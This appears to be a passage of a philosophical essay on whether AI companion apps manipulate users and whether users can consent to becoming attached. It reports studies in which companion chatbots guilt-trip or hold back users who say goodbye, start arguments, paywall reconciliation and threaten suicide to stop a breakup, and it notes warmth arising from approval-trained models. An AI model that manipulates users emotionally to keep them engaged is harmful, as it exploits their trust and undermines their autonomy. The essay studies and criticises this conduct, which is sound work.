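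Whether a bond is worth having also depends on what it replaces. Mikalonytė and colleagues point out that enhanced love may be less desirable than unenhanced love and still be valuable. The same could be true of a bond with an AI. Someone with close friends may see them less often because of time spent with an AI companion. But a person without close friends is not giving up a better friendship, so even a lesser bond may be well worth having.

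## When building attachment is manipulation

Carl wronged Mina by drugging her, even though she came to love him for who he is. A company that builds attachment through conversation uses neither drugs nor force, so if it wrongs its users in a similar way, it is probably by manipulating them. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what they have in common. As a result, some ways of building attachment are manipulation on one account but not on another.

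### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, both of which are done openly. People persuade others by giving them reasons to consider, and coerce them by removing options until only one makes sense. The maker of a companion app persuades a user when it explains what a subscription includes, and comes close to coercing him if it locks away two years of his conversations until he pays.

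Deception means planting a false belief. Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who gets their partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. They treat deception as one of several ways to manipulate people, since a manipulator can also target someone's feelings without saying anything false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind with reasons and doesn't want to force her. He could charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. If all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, it would be wrong to cheer someone up with a smile. So a good account of manipulation has to identify which kinds of influence are wrong and explain why.

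### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too strict. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit this definition if it worked as well as people imagine. But in the encyclopedia's example of Irving trying to influence Tonya, none of his tactics bypasses her reasoning completely. Some manipulators depend on their victims' reasoning. A politician who quotes the Bible only to seem devout relies on religious voters to conclude that he shares their values.

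Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This covertness explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

Guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that an obvious guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and that once people know about an influence they can allow for it. This seems too optimistic, since a woman may know that her mother is guilt-tripping her and still cancel her holiday. The philosopher Radim Belohrad defends a version that handles such cases better, in which only the intention behind the influence has to be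 hidden.

On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards. Fear, for example, goes wrong when it doesn't fit the danger. Iago manipulates Othello by stoking his jealousy, knowing that Othello has nothing to be jealous about.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account, but he rejects it. One problem is that it requires manipulators to have a view about what their victims ought to feel. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale may never have asked himself whether his customers' enthusiasm is justified.

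On Klenk's account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence gives people good reasons. They choose a method because it works, so the salesman is a manipulator. But the account seems to cover too much. A man who wears his best suit on a first date hasn't asked whether the suit is a good reason to like him, but few people would call him a manipulator. Klenk needs a way to excuse him, perhaps by considering how much is at stake for the other person.

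Even a manipulative act might be justified. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation harms people's autonomy but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone has to test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. Some relevant experiments on companion apps now exist.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

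De Freitas and his colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports their finding that some of the apps' replies to a goodbye increased further engagement up to fourteenfold.

Researchers began by auditing six chatbot apps. They ran 200 short conversations on each app, said goodbye after the chatbot's fourth reply and recorded its response. Two of the researchers then judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative. They flagged 59% of the responses on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They flagged none on Flourish, an app for mental wellbeing.

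The audit's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, so summaries disagree about whether the audit covered five apps or six. With Flourish included, the figure is 31%. It applies only when people say goodbye, which nearly a quarter of users did in a preliminary study of three apps.

The researchers sorted the flagged responses into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The table shows how common each tactic was, how many messages people sent after it, and how inclined other people were to stop using an app that used it.

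| Reply to the goodbye | Share of flagged replies | Further messages (average) | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
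| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The most common tactic, protesting that the user is leaving too soon, is also one of the mildest. Friends often do the same, and people rarely think worse of them for it.

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of the five tactics, and participants could then leave or chat for up to 10 more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing. The fourteenfold figure refers to the number of messages people sent after this hint, and is so large partly because people sent almost none after a plain goodbye. They stayed for 98 seconds after the hint, compared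 with 16 after a plain goodbye. An extra 82 seconds matters little if it happens once, but someone who uses a companion every night may get such a reply many times a year.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and with all five tactics, anger explained some of the extra messages, though not the extra time. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers attribute the effect of anger to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. Some people resisted by arguing with the chatbot instead of closing the app. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a tactic. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite about it, and one offered to come back after 8 pm.

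In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. So the hint doesn't depend on attachment, and a company could use it on someone who had just installed the app.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply. They thought all five tactics were more manipulative than a plain goodbye. The hint did not make them more inclined to quit the app, but claiming to be hurt or holding the user back made them much more inclined to quit. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

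Whether the hint is manipulative depends on what follows it. A friend who says "one more thing" at the door usually has something to add. If a chatbot says it only because the hint keeps people in the conversation, its maker is taking advantage of their trust that there is something to hear.

### Companions that need their users

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their conversations in a diary. They described pressure throughout the relationship as well as at the end of a chat. When one participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages trying to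 win it back and had to pay to continue. A third tried to break up with a companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. These are features of an interface that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interests instead of their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), list seven:

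- starting arguments
- isolating users from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing users to continue
- asking for care
- validating users excessively
- gaslighting, or making users doubt their own thoughts

Not all of these are deceptive. General assistants often end an answer by offering more, such as other ways to cook potatoes, and this deceives nobody. It may annoy some users and help others. Whether it belongs on the list depends on whose interests it serves, and it could serve both the user's and the company's.

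The evidence also shows more clearly that these things happen than how often or why they do. Chen and Hiniker studied only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which conversations to share. The paywall after an argument is an example of a company profiting from a pattern. For some of the other patterns, Hiniker and colleagues describe how a company could profit but don't show that any company does.

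De Freitas calls his theory of why pleas for care might work "caregiving capture." Besides the attachment system, people have a caregiving system, which drives them to comfort others. A companion that seems hurt when its user leaves activates both systems. The user gives up a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone in need. He suspects this is especially hard on older people who have lost relatives or pets and have nobody left to look after.

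He predicts that pleas will hold people longer if they are more attached to the companion. He also predicts that some users spend less time with other people partly because they feel responsible for an AI, and not only because it comforts them. Nobody has yet tested either prediction.

So far, the goodbye experiments give the theory little support. Claiming to be hurt was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt didn't explain any of its effect. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and people in longer relationships may react differently. One user told Hiniker and colleagues about a companion that often begged not to be abandoned. The user sometimes pressed a button to get a different reply, then felt bad about erasing the plea.

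### Comparing the accounts on four designs

To see how far the four accounts agree, consider four designs:

- **Guilt at goodbye.** A companion says that it is hurt when its user leaves.
- **Steady warmth.** A company makes its assistant friendly in every conversation.
- **Chosen romance.** A user picks a romantic partner from a menu and gets one.
- **Warmth from training.** An assistant becomes affectionate because its developers trained it on people's approval, although nobody planned the affection.

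| What makes influence manipulative | Guilt at goodbye | Steady warmth | Chosen romance | Warmth from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | No | No | No | No |
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Yes, if the user can't see the purpose | Only if the purpose is hidden | No | No, because nobody intends it |
| The manipulator tries to make beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong | Yes | Only if the company wants users to think the software cares | No, if it is clearly fiction | No, because nobody is trying to |
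| The manipulator doesn't care whether it gives good reasons | Yes | Only if the company chose it just to keep users | No, if the company cares whether it suits the user | Probably |

Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is the clearest case of manipulation. If the software feels nothing, the user has no reason to feel guilty, and the company presumably knows this. On Noggle's account, that is manipulation. Susser and colleagues could also call it manipulation, because the plea is open but its purpose is hidden. Only the view that manipulation must bypass reason excludes this case, since people who hear such a plea can still think about how to respond. One participant who faced repeated emotional pleas from Jessie replied that it had been "more than enough", and kept reassuring it after saying that they were leaving. Excluding such a clear case makes that view hard to accept, at least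 in its strict form.

Whether a chatbot's steady warmth is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. The company can't rule out manipulation just by arguing that every chatbot must have some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

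In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased attachment without making the chatbot noticeably more helpful. Warmth might still help in some settings, for instance if anxious patients describe their symptoms more fully to a friendly assistant. A company that chose warmth for that reason could tell its users so, and few would object. If it instead tried several levels of warmth and kept whichever made users most attached, then on Klenk's account it would be manipulating them, even if its assistant ended up saying the same things.

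Building attachment is hardest to call manipulation when users choose a romantic relationship. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Someone who asks for an artificial girlfriend knows the purpose of its affection, though that may not amount to consent to becoming attached.

However, users have chosen only what they asked for. Someone who chooses a loving partner hasn't chosen one that starts jealous arguments and then charges money to make up. Some users don't choose a romance at all. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked Claude for an essay, and it added an acknowledgement thanking its human partner. She took this as a declaration of love, and a relationship began.

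### Whether manipulation needs intent

Warmth that emerges from training without anyone intending it can be manipulation only if manipulation doesn't require intent. Susser and colleagues hold that it does, as does Noggle. There is good reason to require intent, since a puppy's whimper can make its owner stay at home without the puppy manipulating anyone.

But the requirement makes it easy for companies to escape the charge, because people outside a company can rarely tell whether anyone planned a feature. De Freitas and his colleagues didn't know whether the goodbye tactics came from developers' instructions or emerged from training. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Perhaps nobody at the company intended the threat, but it was just as frightening.

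Klenk's account offers a compromise, because a company can be indifferent without planning anything. Developers who train a chatbot on user approval reward whatever users like, whether or not it gives users good reason to feel close to the software. If the developers do care about this but hadn't noticed the side effect, they are mistaken rather than indifferent, at least until someone shows them what the training has done.

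In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that a company can be responsible for harm it never intended. They rely on an ordinary duty of care, under which people are responsible for harm from the things they make if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it.

Voinea and colleagues compare AI companies with novelists and game developers. Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. After it was published in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly rose, but he could not alter the copies already sold or control how people read them. Game developers can monitor players and issue updates. An AI company has less control than either over the exact words its users will read, but it can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. Replika's maker changed its product after its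 chatbots sexually harassed users. Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies have more responsibility than novelists, even though the companies write less of the text.

They also argue that companies design chatbots as "leaky" fiction, which blurs the line between the story and real life. Chatbots say they missed the user, remember earlier conversations and appear in an interface much like the one people use to text friends. Voinea and colleagues presume that companies do this deliberately for commercial reasons. That is plausible, but their argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because a company could foresee the same effects from features it added for convenience.

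The case for holding companies responsible is convincing, but a company can be responsible for harm without having manipulated anyone. A landlord who ignores a faulty boiler is responsible if the fumes poison his tenants, even though he didn't intend to poison them. The duty of care also applies only to harm. If training made an assistant slightly warmer, and its users grew slightly fonder of it with no ill effects, the company would have breached no duty. Monitoring users for emotional dependence also intrudes on their privacy, because the company has to analyse some of their most intimate conversations.

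A bond that began by accident can also become intentional, if a company keeps it to retain users. Since De Freitas and his colleagues published their audit in 2025, companies that make AI companions have had good reason to check how their products respond to goodbyes. If a company found that guilt-inducing replies kept users from leaving, and kept the replies for that reason, even Susser and colleagues could call it manipulation, provided that users didn't know why the chatbot behaved this way.

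### Whether telling users removes the manipulation

If manipulation is hidden influence, companies should be able to end it by telling users about it, but many users already know that they are talking to software. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up, and Voinea and colleagues recommend reminders of this kind. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants knew that his companion was virtual, but he was still deeply moved when he sent it photographs of the terrible meals he got at work and it replied that it wished it could cook for him.

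Hiniker and colleagues point to decades of research in which people treated computers politely while insisting they knew the machines weren't human. Participants in the goodbye experiments also knew that Jessie was an AI, and many were still careful not to be rude to it.

Voinea and colleagues explain such reactions by treating chatbots as fictional characters, which can move people who know the characters aren't real. On this view, a notice can't be expected to stop the feelings, because they don't depend on believing the character is real. Voinea and colleagues think a notice could still help, mainly when a child or an adult in distress has begun to lose track of what is fiction.

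When an AI companion begs a user to stay, a notice that "this is an AI" also leaves out the most important fact, which is why the companion is begging. A more useful notice would read something like "We tested several goodbyes, and this one keeps people here longest."

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* describes a similar study. For a month, 22 adults talked with a companion called Day without knowing that it had goals for each conversation and kept a psychological profile of each participant. With one participant, the goals included exploring the roots of that person's guilt. When the researchers revealed this at the end, every participant saw the conversations differently, though not all of them minded. One began to think of Day as a mastermind. Another said that people don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works in order to vacuum. A third would rather not have known, because he would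 keep looking for hooks. Because participants learned this only at the end, the study can't show whether knowing earlier would have changed how they behaved.

The goodbye research suggests that it might have. A summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who perceive a manipulative intention are less likely to continue out of curiosity, so explaining the hint to users could weaken its effect. An explanation would probably do less against cruder tactics. When Jessie grabbed people by the arm in a stage direction, they could already see what was going on, and some replied because it annoyed them.

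Fully explaining a technique to users would stop it from being manipulative only on the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence. A mother who tells her daughter she is about to make her feel guilty, and then does it, is still guilt-tripping her. On Noggle's account, a company that deliberately makes users feel guilty for no good reason is manipulating them whether or not it has explained the technique. On Klenk's account, the explanation makes no difference unless the company also starts to care whether users have a reason to stay.

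## Whether users can consent to being made attached

Consent can make permissible what would otherwise be a serious wrong, such as a surgeon cutting someone open. Perhaps users can give a company similar permission to make them attached. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) lists the questions philosophers ask about such permission, including how informed, free and competent a person must be to give it, and what determines which actions it covers. These questions are especially hard for attachment, because becoming attached can change what people want after they have agreed to it.

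### What each part of consent would require

Medical ethicists usually say that informed consent requires competence, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness, and that patients must be able to withdraw it. Competence, the ability to understand and weigh a decision, is the easiest requirement for most adult users to meet, and being lonely doesn't take it away.

To consent to becoming attached to an app, users would need to know which features foster attachment, how strongly they do so, and why the company included them. Companies usually disclose much less. An app's terms of service may explain how the company handles payments and data, while its marketing tends to mention only the attractions. For example, Public Citizen, a US consumer group, quotes the app Lovey-Dovey's promise to make possible "all the conversations you've dreamed of".

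Companies could tell users more, since Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure how different levels of warmth affect people. A notice might read: "This companion will say it misses you. After a month with a similar one, people felt sadder about stopping, and their emotional health was no better." Each company would have to test its own product to make such a notice accurate. A North Carolina bill that Tech Policy Press describes would have users acknowledge that a companion is not sentient and does not feel love. That is useful, but it leaves out how the companion may affect them.

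A notice at sign-up would also miss people who weren't looking for a companion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people sometimes unintentionally form relationships with general assistants they use for work. Someone who opens an account to get help with spreadsheets hasn't agreed to become attached.

Understanding what one is consenting to takes more than reading a notice. For *The ethical use of therapeutic touch in psychedelic-assisted therapy*, McHerron, Barber and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers involved in psychedelic drug trials, including trials in which a therapist may hold a patient's hand while the drug takes effect. Several thought a written form was not enough and wanted patients to discuss the touch beforehand and perhaps practise it. Even then, patients may be unable to predict how they will feel. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted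 treatments in psychiatry* points out that the drugs can change people's beliefs and personalities in the long term, which makes it hard for doctors to explain what patients are agreeing to.

People could practise with a companion too, but using one is how attachment begins. A short trial is probably safe for most people, since Kirk and colleagues detected no lasting effect from a single session.

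Understanding can also fade. After a month with a warm chatbot, Kirk and colleagues' participants scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is really conscious, although most still didn't believe it. A user who was sure at sign-up that her companion felt nothing may be less sure a few months later, even if she has learned nothing new about how it works.

Consent is voluntary when nobody has obtained it by force or manipulation. An essay from the MIT Media Lab suggests that the allure of AI may make consent to interacting with it "illusory". This seems too sweeping for someone downloading a first companion, because they haven't yet felt its allure. They may be choosing it because they are lonely, but that doesn't make the choice involuntary, just as hunger doesn't make buying bread involuntary.

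Companion apps do worst at preserving the user's power to withdraw. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her second-guess the decision. Another participant tried to leave the app Kindroid but couldn't stick to it because the companions' moving faces and gestures seemed so lifelike. Attachment made it hard for both of them to leave, and in the woman's case so did what the companion said when she tried. Nothing in either account suggests that cancelling was technically difficult.

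### How love changes what people want

Earp and Savulescu's defence of love drugs relies on people choosing freely and in line with their higher-order desires. Lopez-Cantero objects that love can change those desires. A choice may then look voluntary, and even match those desires, only because of the bond.

Her main example is the film *Phantom Thread*. Reynolds, a famous dressmaker in the 1950s, treats his partner Alma with contempt. She secretly poisons him and nurses him back to health. He becomes loving and marries her, but soon returns to his old ways. Alma poisons him again, and this time she tells him while he is eating. He smiles and keeps eating. They repeat the cycle.

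The first poisoning is like spiking someone's drink, but Reynolds seems to consent to the second. Lopez-Cantero offers three interpretations:

- **Coercion.** Reynolds wanted to be a cold, solitary genius. He goes along with the poisoning only as a way of coping with what Alma has done to him.
- **Revelation.** He wanted a loving relationship all along, but his temper got in the way. Being ill showed him what he wanted.
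- **Personal change.** He really did want to be solitary, and being ill and cared for gave him a new higher-order desire to love Alma.

Nobody watching can tell which of these is right, and Lopez-Cantero thinks Reynolds himself may not know. If he has changed, he now acts on his own higher-order desire, but he has that desire because someone poisoned him.

The film is extreme, but Lopez-Cantero thinks ordinary couples change each other's desires too. She imagines Pedro, who thinks rock climbing is a silly fashion. Then he falls in love with Ingrid, a keen climber, starts climbing for her sake, and gradually comes to love it. Some philosophers think nobody can truly love without being open to this kind of influence. Years later, when the marriage is fading, Ingrid persuades Pedro to try a love drug. She doesn't threaten or trick him, but he may agree because he cares about her, not because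 he wants to save the marriage.

Lopez-Cantero doesn't conclude that Pedro's choice is invalid. She suggests judging such influences with relational accounts of autonomy, which treat autonomy as a set of skills that relationships can strengthen or weaken. These skills include questioning, evaluating and imagining alternatives. Climbing might have taught Pedro something about himself, whereas an abusive partner can wear down a person's ability to direct her own life.

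This is a good test for companions, and some would fail it. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. A friend might say the same once, out of kindness, but someone who hears it every time may get worse at judging when to persevere. Leuenberger adds in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that other people shape our self-image, for example by laughing at our jokes, and that AI can too. A companion could therefore change a user's idea of who they are as well as what they want.

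All this makes it hard to interpret an attached user who says she is happy to continue. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of relationship-seeking AI increased people's wish for AI companionship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a flattering AI, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When offered a choice of AI styles, most people preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

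Wanting more of something after trying it isn't necessarily suspicious. People who learn to appreciate opera want more of it, but they usually enjoy it more too. Kirk and colleagues' participants, by contrast, found the warm chatbots less engaging as the month went on. Some may still have discovered something they valued, but wanting more of something while finding it less engaging is a reason not to treat an attached user's "yes" as proof that the attachment is good for her.

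### Ruth's two decisions

Suppose Ruth moves to a new town in January and signs up for an AI companion called Milo to have someone to talk to in the evenings. She reads a clear notice about attachment and agrees to it. By June she talks to Milo every night and would miss it badly. The company then offers her a more expensive tier, in which Milo becomes a romantic partner that sends her loving messages during the day.

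When Ruth agreed in January to have Milo as a friend, and only as a friend, the bond could not yet influence her decision. Nobody mentioned the new tier until June, so only her consent then can cover it. By that point she knows Milo better than any notice could have described it, but she is also attached. Whether her consent is good enough depends partly on how the company makes the offer.

If Milo makes the offer, turning it down will feel like rejecting Milo. The company could avoid this by making the offer itself, outside the chat. Ruth must also be able to refuse without losing what she already has. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* notes that some users have felt "genuine grief" after losing a companion's affection, and that companies can cause such distress by moving affectionate behaviour behind a paywall. If Milo turned cold in May and the new tier restored its warmth, Ruth would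 be paying to get back what she had lost, and the company would learn little from her acceptance about whether she wanted a romance.

One way to check Ruth's decision is to ask her a year later whether she is glad she made it, but the bond itself may be what makes her glad, as it may be for Reynolds. Asking her after a month without Milo would be more informative, though not conclusive, since people who have just divorced may judge a good marriage too harshly. Later approval also can't justify what a company did without permission, just as Mina's love for Carl didn't excuse him for drugging her.

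Ruth could instead set limits in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Ethicists call this a Ulysses contract. In January, Ruth might rule out romance, cap her spending and have Milo stop talking at 11 pm. Such limits would be one way to give users meaningful control over how deep and intense these interactions become, which *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) says respecting autonomy involves.

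Psychedelic trials already use something similar. Researchers interviewed by McHerron and colleagues agreed that patients could withdraw consent to touch at any time but could not extend it while under the drug's influence. An app could let Ruth tighten her limits immediately but make it harder to loosen them. One psychologist worried, however, that refusing to hold a frightened patient's hand could leave the patient feeling abandoned, and another suggested alternatives, such as wrapping the patient in a blanket.

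However, attachment can last for years, whereas a drug wears off within hours. If Ruth could never loosen her limits while she was attached, her January self might control her indefinitely. A similar problem arises with the Parkinson's patient who became manic after brain surgery. The philosopher Walter Glannon found it paradoxical that an autonomous decision to have treatment could cost someone the capacity to make later decisions about it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, thinks advance instructions could help when a patient can no longer decide. But if only the patient's personality had changed, Richter thinks removing the device would be far too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for it beforehand.

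Ruth has changed by June, but she is still competent, so her January limits should delay her decision, not prevent it. For instance, she might have to wait two weeks before unlocking the romantic tier, and Milo would not be allowed to mention it meanwhile.

A regular review could also help, as long as Milo isn't involved. UK courts have dealt with a comparable problem when one spouse guarantees the other's debts. In a judgment published by Judiciary NI (2026), a wife had signed guarantees at her husband's request and, on the face of it, gained nothing by doing so. Under rules the House of Lords set out in 2001, a solicitor should explain the risks to a wife in this position face to face, without her husband present. As the property magazine Estates Gazette explains, the solicitor doesn't usually have to approve of the deal.

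For Ruth, this could mean a page every three months that shows the hours and money she has spent next to what she said she wanted in January, with options to continue, cut back or stop. The company would have a financial interest in making this a formality, and even solicitors' advice to wives has often been superficial. Someone outside the company would do it better. In one psychedelic trial, a senior research officer phones patients after their first session with the drug so they can raise concerns they might not mention to their therapists.

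Ruth's consent in June should count if the offer comes from the company, she can refuse it without losing anything she already has, and she still wants it after the wait. Milo will have influenced her decision, but people in love make most of their important decisions under each other's influence.

### Consenting to manipulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly think manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The usual worry is that someone has manipulated a person into agreeing. Whether a person can freely agree to be manipulated later is a different question.

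Users sometimes seem able to consent to having a chatbot influence their emotions. A man recovering from a knee operation might ask a chatbot to make him feel guilty whenever he skips his exercises. When it does, he has little to complain about, because he chose the method to serve his own goal and can tell the chatbot to stop. The chatbot hasn't wronged him, whether or not manipulation is wrong by definition. If it is, his consent means that he isn't being manipulated; otherwise, his consent makes the manipulation acceptable.

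Consent has to be fairly specific. A user who agrees to "We may use engaging conversational techniques" wouldn't know that her companion will act hurt when she says goodnight. Even if she knew exactly what it would do, its show of hurt might still be manipulative, but she might want it anyway, perhaps because she enjoys melodrama and has asked for a clingy character.

Manipulating someone's decision to withdraw is much harder to justify. Suppose a user agrees that her companion may do whatever it takes to stop her leaving. Her agreement permits this only while she can still take it back, and the company is using it to stop her from doing so. A Ulysses contract also holds people to an earlier decision, but it serves their own goals, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could get home. A companion that pleads with its user to stay may serve only the company's wish to keep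 a subscriber. If she means to leave, the companion should stop pleading, even if she once asked it to plead.

### What agreeing to a bond covers

Someone who agrees to a boxing match has agreed to be punched, but not after the bell. Similarly, someone who wants a loving AI companion has presumably agreed to warmth and to being remembered, but not necessarily to its jealous arguments or midnight pleas for reassurance.

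Companies have an incentive to ask for consent to everything at once. In the psychedelic research, one neuroscientist described a form that mentioned touch but gave patients no separate choice about it, so that "they just consent to the whole darn study". Many of the researchers preferred to get consent in stages. App makers could do the same, but if every feature had its own box, users would soon tick them without reading. A sensible compromise would be to ask separately about any technique that a reasonable user might refuse if she knew about it.

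Users can also refuse something and get it anyway. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex. They argued, but the companion didn't change. Her agreement to a romantic relationship didn't cover that behavior.

Updates also complicate consent because they can change the companion a user agreed to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then withdrew it within days. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that it is not enough for a company to disclose in its terms of service that it can make such changes. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust takes on obligations that a disclaimer in the contract cannot cancel. Lange thinks the same is true of companies that encourage people to rely on a companion.

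Lange also compares companions to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for the words, because they weren't his, and speaking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano. Similarly, a user can complain to her companion about an update, but the companion didn't make it. Lange concludes that there is a strong, though not decisive, moral reason against designing products that invite the expectations of a personal relationship while the company can rewrite one side of it.

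Lange is right about disclaimers, but the wider conclusion is less convincing for users who know exactly what the company can do and want the companion anyway. Lange replies that the design produces expectations of commitment regardless of what users believe about AI. But a user can feel such an expectation and still know she has no right to rely on it. She can accept the risk that her companion will change, although the company should warn her before changing it.

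### Minors and people in crisis

Competence to consent depends on the decision as well as the person. A 14-year-old can decide to use a chatbot for French homework, but to consent to becoming attached, she would have to foresee how attachment might change what she wants. People mostly learn this from relationships she hasn't had yet. Her parents can permit her to use the app, whatever age the law sets, but they may have little idea what the chatbot says to her. So a company can't justify making children attached by their consent. It would have to show that the attachment is good for them, much as doctors must when they treat a child.

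Teenagers are still learning what consent means. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a role-play in which a user told the companion to stop and it openly said it would continue. The study warns that this could teach teenagers to treat a refusal as negotiable.

Adults in crisis are a different case, since many can still make decisions. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2018) explains that disorders treated with deep brain stimulation, including severe depression, can impair memory, attention and planning, and so may affect the capacity to consent. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether a particular person can decide. But people who are isolated or mentally unwell often seek out chatbots, so companies can't treat them as rare exceptions. Others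 become vulnerable only later, perhaps when they lose a job or a partner.

It would be cruel to turn away someone who opens an app at 3 am after a bereavement. The company can let them talk but wait to offer anything that needs careful consent, such as a romantic persona or a yearly subscription, until they have had time to recover.

### Why not leave adults alone?

Adults take great emotional risks with each other without signing a consent form, such as marrying someone they met six weeks ago or moving abroad for someone who may leave them. Love clouds their judgement and changes what they want, but we still treat their choices as their own. If attachment made consent invalid, no happily married person could validly decide to stay married. Earp and Savulescu hold that mature adults should be free to choose what they think is best for them, even if other people find it foolish. It is hard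 to see why adults may risk their savings and emotional wellbeing on an unreliable partner but need protection from an app.

Protecting people from companions could also do harm. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that AI companions may offer connection that is otherwise out of reach for people with social anxiety, past trauma or no one nearby. An autistic participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt that his companion understood his problems with his family, and he thought it was worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health. It would be insulting to make him prove that his wish for a companion was really his own.

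Such a test might not work, because nobody can easily tell a legitimate change of mind from one that isn't the person's own. Lopez-Cantero cites a man who decided against resuscitation, then changed his mind after talking to his wife just before surgery. His doctor suspected undue pressure, but the bioethicist Anita Ho thought that patients' autonomy can improve when they consult people close to them.

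These are strong reasons to let competent adults have AI companions without questioning whether they really want one, but much weaker reasons for companies to tell users nothing. People don't give each other consent forms on dates, but we expect doctors and financial advisers to explain the risks of what they offer, because they are professionals who know much more than their clients. A company that has tested its companion on thousands of people is in a similar position. The company also takes no emotional risk, unlike a person on a date.

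The company can tell Ruth what it knows about attachment and let her set her own waiting periods while still leaving the decision to her. Mandatory waiting periods would be more paternalistic, so the case for imposing them on every adult is weaker. If Ruth understands what she is choosing and still wants Milo as a partner, the company doesn't need her to prove that she would have wanted this without Milo's influence.

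## Profiting from loneliness and from bonds already formed

A company might wrong Leo, the widower with the companion app, by exploiting him, which means taking unfair advantage of his weakness or need. It could do this even if it told him everything it knows about attachment, avoided manipulative tactics and let him cancel whenever he liked.

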